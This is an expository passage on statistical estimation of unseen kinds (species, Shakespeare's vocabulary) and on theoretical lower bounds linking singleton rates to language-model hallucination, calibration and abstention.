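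The counts also depend on which forms are treated as the same word. Thisted and Efron matched "pass'd" in the poem with the two-syllable "passed", which occurs three times in the known works. In *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship*, Sams and Matthews argue that it should have been matched with the one-syllable form, which occurs 45 times. They also found ten new words in the Oxford edition of the poem, compared with nine in Thisted and Efron's text. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and Matthews later said it contained major errors.

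### Beyond twice the data

The garden list from the first section shows what happens to the series when t is larger than 1. For 20 more birds, it gives 4 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 4 new kinds, which is reasonable. For 40 more it gives

8 − 4 + 8 − 16 + 128 = 124,

three times as many new kinds as there are birds. If the birdwatcher had seen eight sparrows instead of seven, the last term would be −256 and the estimate would be −260. Sparrows provide almost no information about kinds that have not yet appeared, but their term dominates because the series multiplies it by 2⁷. The butterfly counts are worse. With t = 2, which would mean four more years of trapping, the sum is 8,388 after 15 terms and about minus 29 million after 24.

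These wild values would still average out to the right answer if the sampling were repeated many times. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that, under the Poisson model, the series is the only estimate that is correct on average for every population. Any method that works for larger t must therefore introduce some systematic error to greatly reduce the random error.

Good and Toulmin suggested Euler's transformation, an old technique for making alternating series converge. Efron and Thisted showed that it amounts to taking a weighted average of the series' running totals. Successive totals overshoot in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels much of the error. For t = 10 and nine terms, the averaging reduces the multiplier of f9 from a billion to 0.424.

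The number of terms is then hard to choose. For a new body of work ten times as long as the known one, nine terms give 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994. Nineteen terms give 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566, which makes the estimate useless. But the small standard error for nine terms doesn't include the systematic error. For the least favourable population, the nine-term estimate could be too low by over 130,000 words, more than four times the number of distinct words already seen.

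The extended version of Fisher's model gives 57,704 for the same question. It fits the known counts closely, giving 4,305 words used twice (the actual count is 4,343) and 2,281 used three times (the actual count is 2,292). But the model must eventually fail, as Efron and Thisted acknowledged, because its prediction grows without limit as t increases and nobody knows infinitely many words.

They therefore asked what range of answers the counts allow. They considered every possible vocabulary, with any number of words and any mixture of common and rare ones, and kept those whose expected counts were within one standard deviation of the smooth curve through Shakespeare's counts. This had to hold for the number of words used once, twice and so on up to nine times, and for the total of the rest. They then used *linear programming*, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity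 under a set of constraints, to find which of these vocabularies would produce the fewest and the most new words.

| Size of new work relative to known works, t | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| unlimited | 35,554 | no limit |

The bottom row covers all the words Shakespeare knew but did not use. It has no upper limit because, as with the rare kinds in the lopsided population, we can't tell from the counts how many very rare words there are. Efron and Thisted concluded from the lower limit of 35,554 that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words than he used. Allowing two standard deviations instead of one lowers the limit to 30,845.

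A second calculation gave almost the same result. Efron and Thisted adjusted the nine-term estimate so that, on average, it would not exceed the true number, whatever the vocabulary. For t = 10 this gave 38,015, and subtracting one standard error left 34,618. In both calculations the lower limit rises very little beyond t = 10, so they concluded that the counts contain hardly any further information about longer works.

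### Stopping the series at random

Many researchers used the Efron-Thisted estimate over the next four decades, but nobody had proved how accurate it was for t above 1, and there was no clear rule for choosing the number of terms. Orlitsky and colleagues supplied both the proof and the rule. They first show that simply stopping the series after a fixed number of terms fails. Whatever that number is, the last term dominates for some population, typically one where most kinds appear about that many times, and a larger sample doesn't remove the error.

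The error does tend to change sign from one stopping point to the next, however. Orlitsky and colleagues therefore choose the stopping point L at random and average over all its possible values. No one has to draw any random numbers to do this. The term for fr is included whenever L is at least r, so its average contribution is the original term multiplied by the probability that L ≥ r:

P(L ≥ 1) f1t − P(L ≥ 2) f2t² + P(L ≥ 3) f3t³ − …

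The weights fall quickly enough to offset the growth of tʳ. The weighted sum is called the *smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator*, and its versions differ in the distribution they use for L. In the Efron-Thisted version, L is the number of successes in k independent trials, each with success probability 1/(1 + t). Orlitsky and colleagues found that a success probability of 2/(2 + t) gives a stronger guarantee, with k equal to half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up.

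In the butterfly example, the whole collection has 9,031 individuals, according to R Documentation's *corbet*. For t = 2, the rule gives k = 5 and a success probability of one half, so L behaves like the number of heads in five tosses of a fair coin.

| r | Species, fr | Original term | Chance that L ≥ r | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | +236 | 31/32 | +228.6 |
| 2 | 74 | −296 | 26/32 | −240.5 |
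| 3 | 44 | +352 | 16/32 | +176.0 |
| 4 | 24 | −384 | 6/32 | −72.0 |
| 5 | 29 | +928 | 1/32 | +29.0 |

All later terms have a weight of zero. The total is about 121 new species in four more years, whereas the original series gave minus 29 million. The standard error is about 47, so the 149 species that Fisher's curve predicts would not be surprising.

Orlitsky and colleagues tested their version on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. From a random 20% of the play (t = 4), it accurately estimated the total number of distinct words. It did similarly well with a continuous passage from the beginning, even though neighbouring words are not independent draws. It was more accurate than ecologists' existing estimators on the play, on bacteria from human skin and on American surnames. However, two of those estimators matched the true value on an artificial population in which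 every kind was equally common, the case they were designed for.

### How far ahead any method can see

The guarantee concerns the worst possible population. Orlitsky and colleagues take the difference between the predicted and actual numbers of new kinds and divide it by nt, the size of the further sample, because there can't be more new kinds than observations. They then square the result and average it over samples. For the smoothed estimator, this error is at most a constant times

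n^(−1/t) = e^(−(ln n)/t).

The error therefore depends on how t compares with ln n, the natural logarithm of the sample size. If t is much smaller than ln n, the error is close to zero. If t grows in proportion to ln n, the error levels off at a fixed value, and lowering that value requires a smaller multiple of ln n.

They also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. Suppose a population has at most k kinds, each with a probability of at least 1/k. A further sample several times larger than k would reveal nearly all of them, so adding an accurate prediction of the number of new kinds in that sample to the number already seen would give a close estimate of the total. But an earlier theorem by Yihong Wu and Pengkun Yang shows that estimating the total to within a small fraction of k takes a sample of at least about k/ln k. With n observations, this is possible only for k up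 to roughly n ln n, ignoring constant factors. A further sample of that size is ln n times as large as the original, so t = ln n, and a method that worked well far beyond this point would contradict the theorem.

For n = 600,000, ln n is about 13.3. This does not mean that a sample of 600,000 gives good predictions for a further sample 13 times as large. The constants matter, and the formula that Orlitsky and colleagues derive for very large n gives a rough idea of them:

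| Typical error allowed, as a share of the further sample | Largest t for n = 600,000 | Size of the further sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2.6 | 1.6 million |
| 10% | about 5 | 3 million |
| 40% | about 13 | 8 million |

An error of 40% is hardly better than having no data, because always guessing that half of the further observations would be new kinds could never be wrong by more than 50%. The range grows very slowly with more data. Increasing the sample tenfold, to six million, extends the range by only about 17%, and doubling the range would require squaring the sample size, to 360 billion observations.

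Even the 10% guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For a second body of Shakespeare's work, 10% of the further sample is about 88,000 words, almost eight times the predicted number of new words. The estimate had a standard error of only 178 words, because Shakespeare's vocabulary is far from the worst case, in which new kinds can make up a large part of the further sample.

An assumption about the population can also extend the range. Fisher's curve, applied to a sample of 440 moths (ln n is about 6), predicted the number of new species in a further sample 35 times as large, with an error of about a fifth. But a good fit to the existing counts isn't enough to justify such an assumption. The Shakespeare counts fit their curve almost perfectly, but vocabularies that agree with those counts about equally well would yield anywhere from 34,640 to 86,600 new words at t = 10.

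## Can the total number of kinds be known?

We can't set an upper limit on richness from a sample without an assumption about how rare the kinds can be. Suppose we add a million new kinds to any population, with probabilities that sum to ε, and scale the other probabilities down to make room. A sample of n observations misses all the new kinds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and it then looks exactly like a sample from the original population. For the 9,031 butterflies in Corbet's collection and an ε of one in a million, that happens 99.1% of the time. The figure would be the same if a billion kinds shared the ε, so we can't tell from the counts whether those kinds exist.

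This also rules out a useful margin of error. Suppose a method produces an upper limit on richness that is correct for at least 95% of samples, whatever the population. If there are a billion extra kinds, the limit must exceed a billion in at least 95% of samples. But nearly all of those samples could equally have come from the population without the extra kinds, so the limit must exceed a billion almost as often there. We can make the number of extra kinds as large and ε as small as we like, so the limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, proved a result of this form for the odds that a sample misses a kind. They quote I. J. Good's opinion that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound to that number".

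### The fewest kinds that fit the counts

The statistician Anne Chao published the best-known lower bound in 1984. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain it with the Good-Turing formulas. The unseen kinds have a total probability of about f1/n. A kind seen once has an average probability of r\*/n, where r\* = 2f2/f1. An unseen kind should be no more common, on average, than a kind seen once, so dividing the first quantity by the second gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

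f0 ≥ (f1/n) ÷ (2f2/(f1n)) = f1²/(2f2).

The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that (Σab)² ≤ Σa² × Σb² for any two lists of numbers a and b. Let λ again be the number of times a particular kind should appear in the sample. Under the Poisson model, the expected values of f0, f1 and f2 are Σe^(−λ), Σλe^(−λ) and Σλ²e^(−λ)/2. As *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* shows, setting a = e^(−λ/2) and b = λe^(−λ/2) gives

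(expected f1)² ≤ expected f0 × 2 × expected f2.

Rearranging this and putting in the observed counts gives Chao's estimate of richness, S + f1²/(2f2), where S is the number of kinds seen. Ecologists call it *Chao1*.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only when λ is the same for every kind. Chao and Colwell point out that, in practice, the rare kinds need only be about equally common, because common kinds hardly affect f0, f1 or f2. The lopsided population from the first section meets this condition. After 100,000 observations, a collector would have seen the ten common kinds and about 952 of the 10,000 rare ones, about 905 of them once and 45 twice. Chao's formula gives about 9,050 unseen kinds, which is correct, although the collector has seen less than a tenth of the total. Dividing the number of kinds seen by the coverage gives a total of only 971.

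For the butterflies, the formula gives 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94 more species, for a total of 714. Fisher's curve also gave 94, but this is a coincidence, since his figure was a prediction for two more years of trapping and the formula gives a minimum for all the species still unseen. For Shakespeare, the formula gives 14,376²/(2 × 4,343), or about 23,800 more words.

Efron and Thisted's lower limit was much higher, at 35,554, because they used more of the counts. Chao's formula uses only f1 and f2, and gives the smallest number of unseen words that fits them. That minimum assumes all the rare words are equally common, each with an expected count of λ = 2f2/f1 = 0.60. But Shakespeare used 2,292 words exactly three times, and under this assumption there would be only about 875. His rare words must differ in how rare they are, and the rarest of them add more to the unseen words than to the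 words used once or twice.

Mao and Lindsay showed that Chao's bound is the first in a rising series of lower bounds, each using two more counts than the last. The second uses f1 to f4 and raises the minimum for the butterflies from 94 to 131. Later bounds are closer to the truth on average but have larger random error because they depend on more counts.

### Two other estimators and some tests

The *jackknife* uses the number of kinds lost when the sample shrinks by one observation to estimate how many are missing. Removing one observation at random, as in the derivation of the Good-Turing estimate, shortens the list by f1/n kinds on average. If the number of missing kinds falls in proportion to 1/n, this loss implies that about f1 kinds are missing in total. The first-order jackknife therefore estimates richness as S + f1. The second-order version, which Schmitz and Rahmann give as S +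 2f1 − f2, allows for a more complicated decline. The two versions add 118 and 162 species, respectively, to the butterfly list.

Neither version can do well when most kinds are unseen, because the first can at most double the number of kinds observed and the second can at most triple it. For the lopsided population after 100,000 observations, they give totals of about 1,870 and 2,730, while the true total is 10,010.

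The *abundance-based coverage estimator*, or ACE, treats rare and abundant kinds separately, usually drawing the line at ten observations. *Spatiotemporal distribution, abundance, diversity and risk of human exposure*, a survey of sand flies in Belize, gives the formula as

richness = S(abundant) + S(rare)/C + (f1/C)γ².

Here C is the Good-Turing coverage calculated from the rare kinds alone. The last term raises the estimate when the rare kinds are not equally common, and γ² measures how much their frequencies vary. Unlike Chao1, ACE uses all the counts up to ten. It adds 92 species to the butterfly list, but lowering the cutoff to five observations reduces this to 82, and raising it to 20 increases it to 113. Schmitz and Rahmann warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

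*A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* reports average estimates for repeated samples from a community of 1,000 species:

| Observations | Species seen | Chao1 | First-order jackknife | Chao1 intervals containing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 389 | 786 | 629 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 574 | 900 | 862 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 772 | 971 | 1,040 | 86% |

The jackknife is too low at first and then too high, so it can't serve as a lower bound. Chao1 stays below 1,000 on average and accounts for well over half of the unseen species. The last column is about the 95% confidence interval usually reported with Chao1, which for the butterflies runs from 679 to 770 species. This interval has a finite upper end only because it is computed as if the lower bound were the true richness. With 389 species seen, the interval did not contain the true number more than two-thirds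 of the time.

The results are similar for real groups of insects. *Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* tested several estimators on groups whose number of species was already known. The estimates became reasonably reliable only when the sample contained at least 50% to 60% of the species. With half of the species sampled, the worst estimates were off by a factor of about 1.9, although the average estimate was considerably better. A user with a new data set doesn't know whether the sample contains enough of the species, because calculating that proportion requires the total number being estimated.

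### Comparing two communities

Ecologists often want to know which of two places has more species, and lower bounds can't settle that. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) reproduces counts of beetles sampled at two sites at Osa in Costa Rica. The old-growth forest yielded 112 species from 237 beetles, and the second-growth forest, which had regrown after clearing, yielded 140 species from 976. Chao1 gives minimum totals of 465 species for the old-growth forest and 284 for the second-growth forest, but the second-growth forest could exceed its minimum by enough to have more species than the old-growth forest.

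The raw counts are no better, because the larger sample was more likely to include rare species. The traditional remedy is *rarefaction*, which calculates how many species a random part of the larger sample would contain on average. This average is the sum of each species' chance of appearing in that part. A random half of the garden list, for example, would contain about 5.6 of its eight kinds. A random 237 of the second-growth beetles would contain about 70 species, well below the 112 from the old-growth forest.

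Samples of equal size can still be misleading. Suppose one community has ten equally common kinds, and another has one kind with half the probability and 50 kinds with 1% each. Ten observations reveal 6.5 kinds on average in the first and 5.8 in the second, so the community with ten kinds appears richer than the one with 51. On average, half of the observations in the second sample are of a single kind, and its coverage is only 55%, compared with 65% for the first.

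Chao and Jost therefore compare samples at equal coverage. A sample from the second community reaches 65% coverage at about 36 observations and contains about 16 kinds, which reverses the ranking. In the Osa samples, 84 of the 237 old-growth beetles were singletons, so the coverage is about 65%. The second-growth sample had 70 singletons among 976 beetles, so its coverage is 93%, and just 56 of its beetles are enough to reach 65%.

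| Basis of comparison | Old-growth species | Second-growth species |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught | 112 | 140 |
| 237 beetles from each site | 112 | 70 |
| 65% coverage at each site | 112 | 31 |

The old-growth forest has 1.6 times as many beetle species as the second-growth forest in samples of equal size, and 3.6 times as many in samples of equal coverage. Comparing samples of equal size understates the contrast because a sample of 237 beetles covers 85% of the second-growth community but only 65% of the old-growth one.

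Comparing samples at equal coverage doesn't guarantee the right order either. Below about 54% coverage, the invented community with ten kinds is still ahead. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013) describe a community of 1,120 species that is ahead of one with 201 in small and large samples but behind it in medium-sized ones. The order switches in the same way whether samples are compared by size or by coverage. A ranking at 65% coverage therefore applies only to samples at that coverage, and ranking the full totals would require information about the kinds still unseen.

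### What a minimum probability makes possible

Richness can be estimated, and not just bounded from below, if no kind is rarer than some known limit. In *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant (2017) consider k buckets that each contain one object, where some of the objects may be identical. Every distinct object is in at least one bucket, so a randomly chosen bucket contains it with probability at least 1/k. They proved that opening about k/ln k buckets, times a constant that depends on the error allowed, is enough to estimate the number of distinct objects to within a small fraction of k. They first presented this result in 2011.

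Before Valiant and Valiant's work, no known method could estimate the number of kinds from a sample whose size was a vanishing fraction of k, even with an allowed error of 49% of k. They reconstruct the shape of the population, meaning how many kinds there are at each level of probability, by finding one whose expected counts match the observed table. They then calculate the total number of kinds from that shape. Their method modifies the linear programming that Efron and Thisted applied to Shakespeare.

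In *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, Wu and Yang (2015) sharpened the result. They showed that the necessary sample size is a constant times (k/ln k) × (ln(1/error))², with the error expressed as a fraction of k, and they determined the constant to within a factor of six for large k. For k = 1,000,000 and an error of 5%, their formulas give between about 44,000 and 260,000 observations. Counting only the kinds seen would take about three million observations to guarantee the same accuracy.

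Their estimator also shows why the minimum probability is needed. It adds up a weight for each kind, based on how often the kind appeared. An unseen kind must get a weight of zero. For a kind with probability p, the average error is e^(−np) × P(p), where P is a polynomial that equals −1 when p = 0. An error of −1 means that the estimate misses the kind completely. Wu and Yang choose the polynomial that rises from −1 and then stays as close to zero as possible for all rare kinds with probabilities of 1/k or more. The smaller 1/k is, the less room the curve has to rise. With no minimum, any number of kinds could lie where P is still close to −1, and the estimate would miss nearly all of them.

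Knowing that there are at most k kinds is not enough to meet the condition. The lopsided population has 10,010 kinds, but each rare kind has a probability of one in a million, so k must be 1,000,000. The guarantee is then very weak, because an error of 1% of k is 10,000 kinds, about as many as the population contains.

A finite text does set a minimum frequency for its words, since each distinct word appears at least once. Wu and Yang tested their estimator on 20 years of the *New York Times*, which contained 996,640,544 words, 2,047,985 of them distinct. Its estimate of the number of distinct words from a 20% sample was off by about 10%. They attribute this error to sampling whole paragraphs, which breaks the assumption of independent draws.

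For the words that Shakespeare knew, the minimum is a guess. Wu and Yang set it at one divided by the number of words in English, for which they found estimates between 600,000 and one million. Over this range, their estimate of his vocabulary goes from 63,148 to 73,460 words, although the counts stay the same. Even if English had exactly a million words, Shakespeare might have known many that he would use less than once in a million words of writing.

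## Why should facts seen once set a floor on a model's errors?

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala connected the missing mass of a text to the error rate of a language model trained on it. The training text leaves out some facts, and a calibrated model gives the statements missing from the text a total probability about equal to the missing mass. Nearly all of those statements are false, however plausible they sound. The model therefore states falsehoods at a rate close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate, f1/n, estimates.

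Suppose 10 million plausible statements are missing from a model's training text. Only 1,000 of them are true, but those make up 20% of the world's text, and nothing in the training text distinguishes them from the false ones. A calibrated model can divide 20% of its probability equally among all 10 million. These probabilities are right on average, but only one statement in 10,000 is true, so 19.998% of what the model generates is false.

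The conflict is between predicting text and generating it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. A program that suggests words on a phone should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But if the same program generates whole sentences of this type, picking the person, food and day according to their probabilities, almost every sentence will be false.

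### What the argument assumes

Kalai and Vempala make four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement of the type in question.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- True statements are sparse. For every fact there are at least e^s plausible falsehoods, where s is some large number.
- Unseen statements are equally plausible. Given the training text, each is equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected frequency in the world's text.

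They chose ideal conditions to show that models make errors even when the training text is perfect. Errors in the text would normally add to the model's errors. The first assumption is less clearly conservative, since they concede that models might hallucinate less when a document contains several facts.

The last assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call *regularity* and consider the most important, limits the argument to arbitrary facts. It excludes arithmetic and predictable facts, such as what someone who eats the same lunch every day had on Tuesday. Even for arbitrary facts, it seldom holds exactly. Once the text reveals where someone had lunch on Tuesday, any statement that places that lunch elsewhere must be false. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as plausible as the average one, though with a larger error term.

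### The bound and its terms

Under the four assumptions, with probability at least 1 − g,

hallucination rate ≥ f1/n − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/g − √(6 ln(6/g)/n),

where g is again the risk of failure.

Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration by grouping the statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then finding the average frequency of each group's statements in the world's text. Miscalibration is the amount of probability the model would have to move between statements to match these averages.

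The third term covers two ways that probability can go to statements other than unseen falsehoods. Some goes to unseen truths by chance, but truths are so sparse that this amount is at most e^(−s) on average. Some can also go to facts in the training text, if the model groups them with unseen statements and the group's average hides the difference. This amount is also at most e^(−s) on average. Either amount can be larger in a particular case, so the proof applies Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity can exceed ten times its average at most a tenth of the time. This turns the combined bound of 2e^(−s) into 3e^(−s)/g. The last term allows for the sampling error of the Good-Turing estimate.

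For g = 1%, the third term is 300 divided by the number of falsehoods per fact, and the last is about 6.2/√n. Suppose a million posts describe people's lunches, half of them report a fact that no other post mentions, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact. The two terms then subtract 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points, so the floor is about 49% minus the miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated method that errs no more often than f1/n. It memorizes the training facts, divides a total probability of 1 − f1/n equally among them, and divides the remaining f1/n equally among all the unseen statements. This would make a very poor language model, but it shows that no argument could raise the floor much without further assumptions.

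The calibration in the bound applies to whole pieces of information, not individual words. Old n-gram models were naturally calibrated word by word, but Kalai and Vempala point out that hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish. The argument applies only to models good enough to produce plausible statements.

### From generating answers to judging them

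Language models usually respond to prompts, and they can *abstain*, which means replying "I don't know" instead of guessing. The 2024 bound covers neither prompts nor abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a theorem that first appeared in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper. The theorem assumes that prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, that each training example is a prompt with a valid response, and that "I don't know" is always valid.

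Their proof starts with a different task, which is to judge whether a given response is valid. Half of the test items are valid responses from the distribution of the training text, and the other half are wrong responses chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. Let E be the number of wrong responses to a prompt, or the smallest such number if prompts differ. The model accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

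error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and δ is a measure of miscalibration at the threshold 1/E.

A stranger's birthday shows where the factor of two comes from. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test items. Doubling this gives 100%. If the model must name a date, it is wrong with probability 364/365, or 99.7%.

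The general proof handles the two types of misjudgment separately. Each wrong response that the model accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test on its prompt, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. For valid responses that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. If δ is small, the total probability the model gives to responses below the threshold is about the same as their total in real text. Valid responses can account for very little of the model's total, because there are at most V per prompt and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must go to wrong responses.

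This result lets Kalai and colleagues apply what is already known about classification errors. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models seldom misspell words. Other errors arise because the type of model doesn't suit the task. A model that predicts each word from the two before it can't tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "his mind" or "her mind", because the "he" or "she" is too far back. If both versions are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, even though the rule is simple and the training text may contain thousands of examples.

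Invented references may belong in the same category. Authors, publishers and indexes all repeat the titles of publications, so few titles should be singletons, and the floor on errors about them should be close to zero. Yet language models are known for inventing titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore make many errors even when the floor is near zero, but missing facts are not the reason for them.

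### The floor for birthdays

In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the right answer to each prompt is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the right answers to other prompts.

If the training text lacks someone's birthday, nothing about the model can depend on the right date, so we can treat the date as drawn at random after training. Suppose the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates. It then rejects the right date with probability 265/365 and accepts, on average, 100/365 of the wrong ones. Half of the test items are right and half are wrong, so it misclassifies (265/365 + 100/365)/2 = 1/2 of them. Accepting any other number of dates gives the same result. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

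Combining this with the previous inequality gives the theorem. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

A prompt is a singleton if exactly one of the n training examples answers it, not counting examples whose response is "I don't know". The 2 in the second term is for the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The third term accounts for sampling error and the randomness in the right answers.

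Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate, again with probability at least 99%, is at most

singleton rate − (singleton rate)/(E + 1) + 13/√n,

if every prompt has the same number of wrong answers. The method repeats the answers it has seen. For other prompts it abstains as often as the real text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

For birthdays E is 364, so the second term of the floor is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a singleton rate of 20%, the two formulas give:

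| Training examples, n | Floor, before subtracting δ | Ceiling for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The floor disappears below about 330,000 examples, where the third term exceeds what remains of the singleton rate. Below that size, the proof can't guarantee that a model makes any errors, but models trained on less text don't necessarily make fewer.

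The 2024 bound would be useless here even with unlimited text. At 99% confidence, the third term it subtracts is 300 divided by the number of falsehoods per fact. With 364 falsehoods per fact, that is 82 percentage points. The newer theorem subtracts much less because it assumes that the right answers are independent of one another. Lucky guesses about some people then tend to cancel unlucky guesses about others, and the proof no longer needs Markov's inequality.

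Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This percentage, the singleton rate, is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a text gives 200 people's birthdays once each and 800 people's birthdays ten times each. A fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, but they account for only 200 of the 8,200 examples, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The theorem's error rate also weights each person by how often they come up. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, their questions will produce more errors than the singleton rate suggests. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that prompts have the same distribution in the training text as in actual use.

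Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the error floor. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but the text's abstentions reflect what its writers knew, which may not match what the model has learned. Suppose half of the examples about birthdays are abstentions, and a tenth of all the examples are the only answer to their prompt. With enough text, the floor is then close to 10% of all responses, or 20% of those that name a date.

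### Why training keeps δ small

The theorem subtracts δ from the floor, so it gives a useful floor only if δ is small. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling real responses and the model's own, then finding the share of each to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. The difference between the two shares is δ. If 95% of the model's own responses are above the threshold but only 80% of the real ones are, δ is 0.15, and the floor drops by 15 percentage points.

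Such a gap means that the model is overconfident, and training on text prediction tends to correct this. Kalai and colleagues consider a simple adjustment, which is to multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor k and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Write M for the share of the model's own responses above the threshold and T for the share of real ones. Without prompts, the adjustment changes the average logarithmic penalty by

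ln(1 + (k − 1)M) − T ln k.

The slope of this expression at k = 1, where the adjustment does nothing, is M − T, and its absolute value is δ. So unless δ is zero, changing k slightly in one direction improves the model's predictions. In the example, the best value of k is about 0.21, which lowers the average penalty by 0.14. Training changes the model to lower the penalty, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

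A small δ is a weak requirement, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every response the same probability meets it. Some evidence also suggests that real base models are calibrated in stronger senses. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala caution that their bound uses a different type of calibration, which can be infeasible to compute for many models.

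Good prediction alone does not force a model to make errors. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the rest of the time. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its prediction loss per document is at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the ordinary model's, which is a small difference for a long document. But the model is badly miscalibrated, and training would easily make "yay" less common.

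### Why abstention escapes the bound

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, although the title has encouraged the belief that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject that broader reading. Kalai and colleagues describe an obvious counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

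The theorem allows for such systems through δ. Suppose the missing mass for birthdays is 20%, and a model never errs because it gives the right date for everyone in its training text and abstains for everyone else. It gives each of its responses a probability of 1, so all of them are above the threshold. But it gives no probability to the dates that make up 20% of real responses, so only 80% of real responses are above the threshold. δ is the difference, 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no floor.

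Training on text prediction penalizes zero probabilities too heavily for a base model to behave this way. Post-training can optimize for other goals and make the model less calibrated in the process. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers score models. On a test that counts only correct answers, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least slightly better. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might give abstaining less credit than an answer containing errors.

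A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns zero, then answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is three points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. This part of their argument doesn't depend on singletons, but it matters when applying the floor to a finished assistant, because a change in scoring can alter the error rate while the training text stays the same.

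### Innovation instead of calibration

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors, though. Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava show this in *Innovation* by replacing calibration with a simpler property, a model's *innovation rate*, which is the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. If the training text is true, every falsehood is outside it, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that, almost always, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

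Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of statements absent from the training text. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates at all will also hallucinate with probability at least 1 − K/U. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − g,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(gU)).

With 1,000 true statements, 10 million unseen ones and g = 1%, at least 99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. An overconfident model that puts all its probability on a few unseen statements does no better on average than one that spreads it widely, because it has no way of picking the true ones.

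Kalai and Vempala assumed that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the assumption about frequency, their error term becomes n times as large. With a million falsehoods per fact and g = 1%, the bound then guarantees nothing beyond about 3,300 documents, which left open the possibility that enough text could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's inequality doesn't contain n or need the assumption about frequency, so more text can't make a model's innovations true.

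More text can still reduce errors by reducing the innovation rate. As the training text grows, the missing mass shrinks, and a calibrated model needs to give less probability to unseen statements. Das and Srivastava do connect the innovation rate to the missing mass, but only loosely:

innovation rate ≥ (missing mass)/(K + 1) − miscalibration.

With a missing mass of 20% and 1,000 true statements, this result guarantees an innovation rate of only 0.02%, whereas the original bound, with its extra assumption, gives a hallucination rate close to 20%. The weaker result shows that some errors must occur but is of little use for predicting how many.

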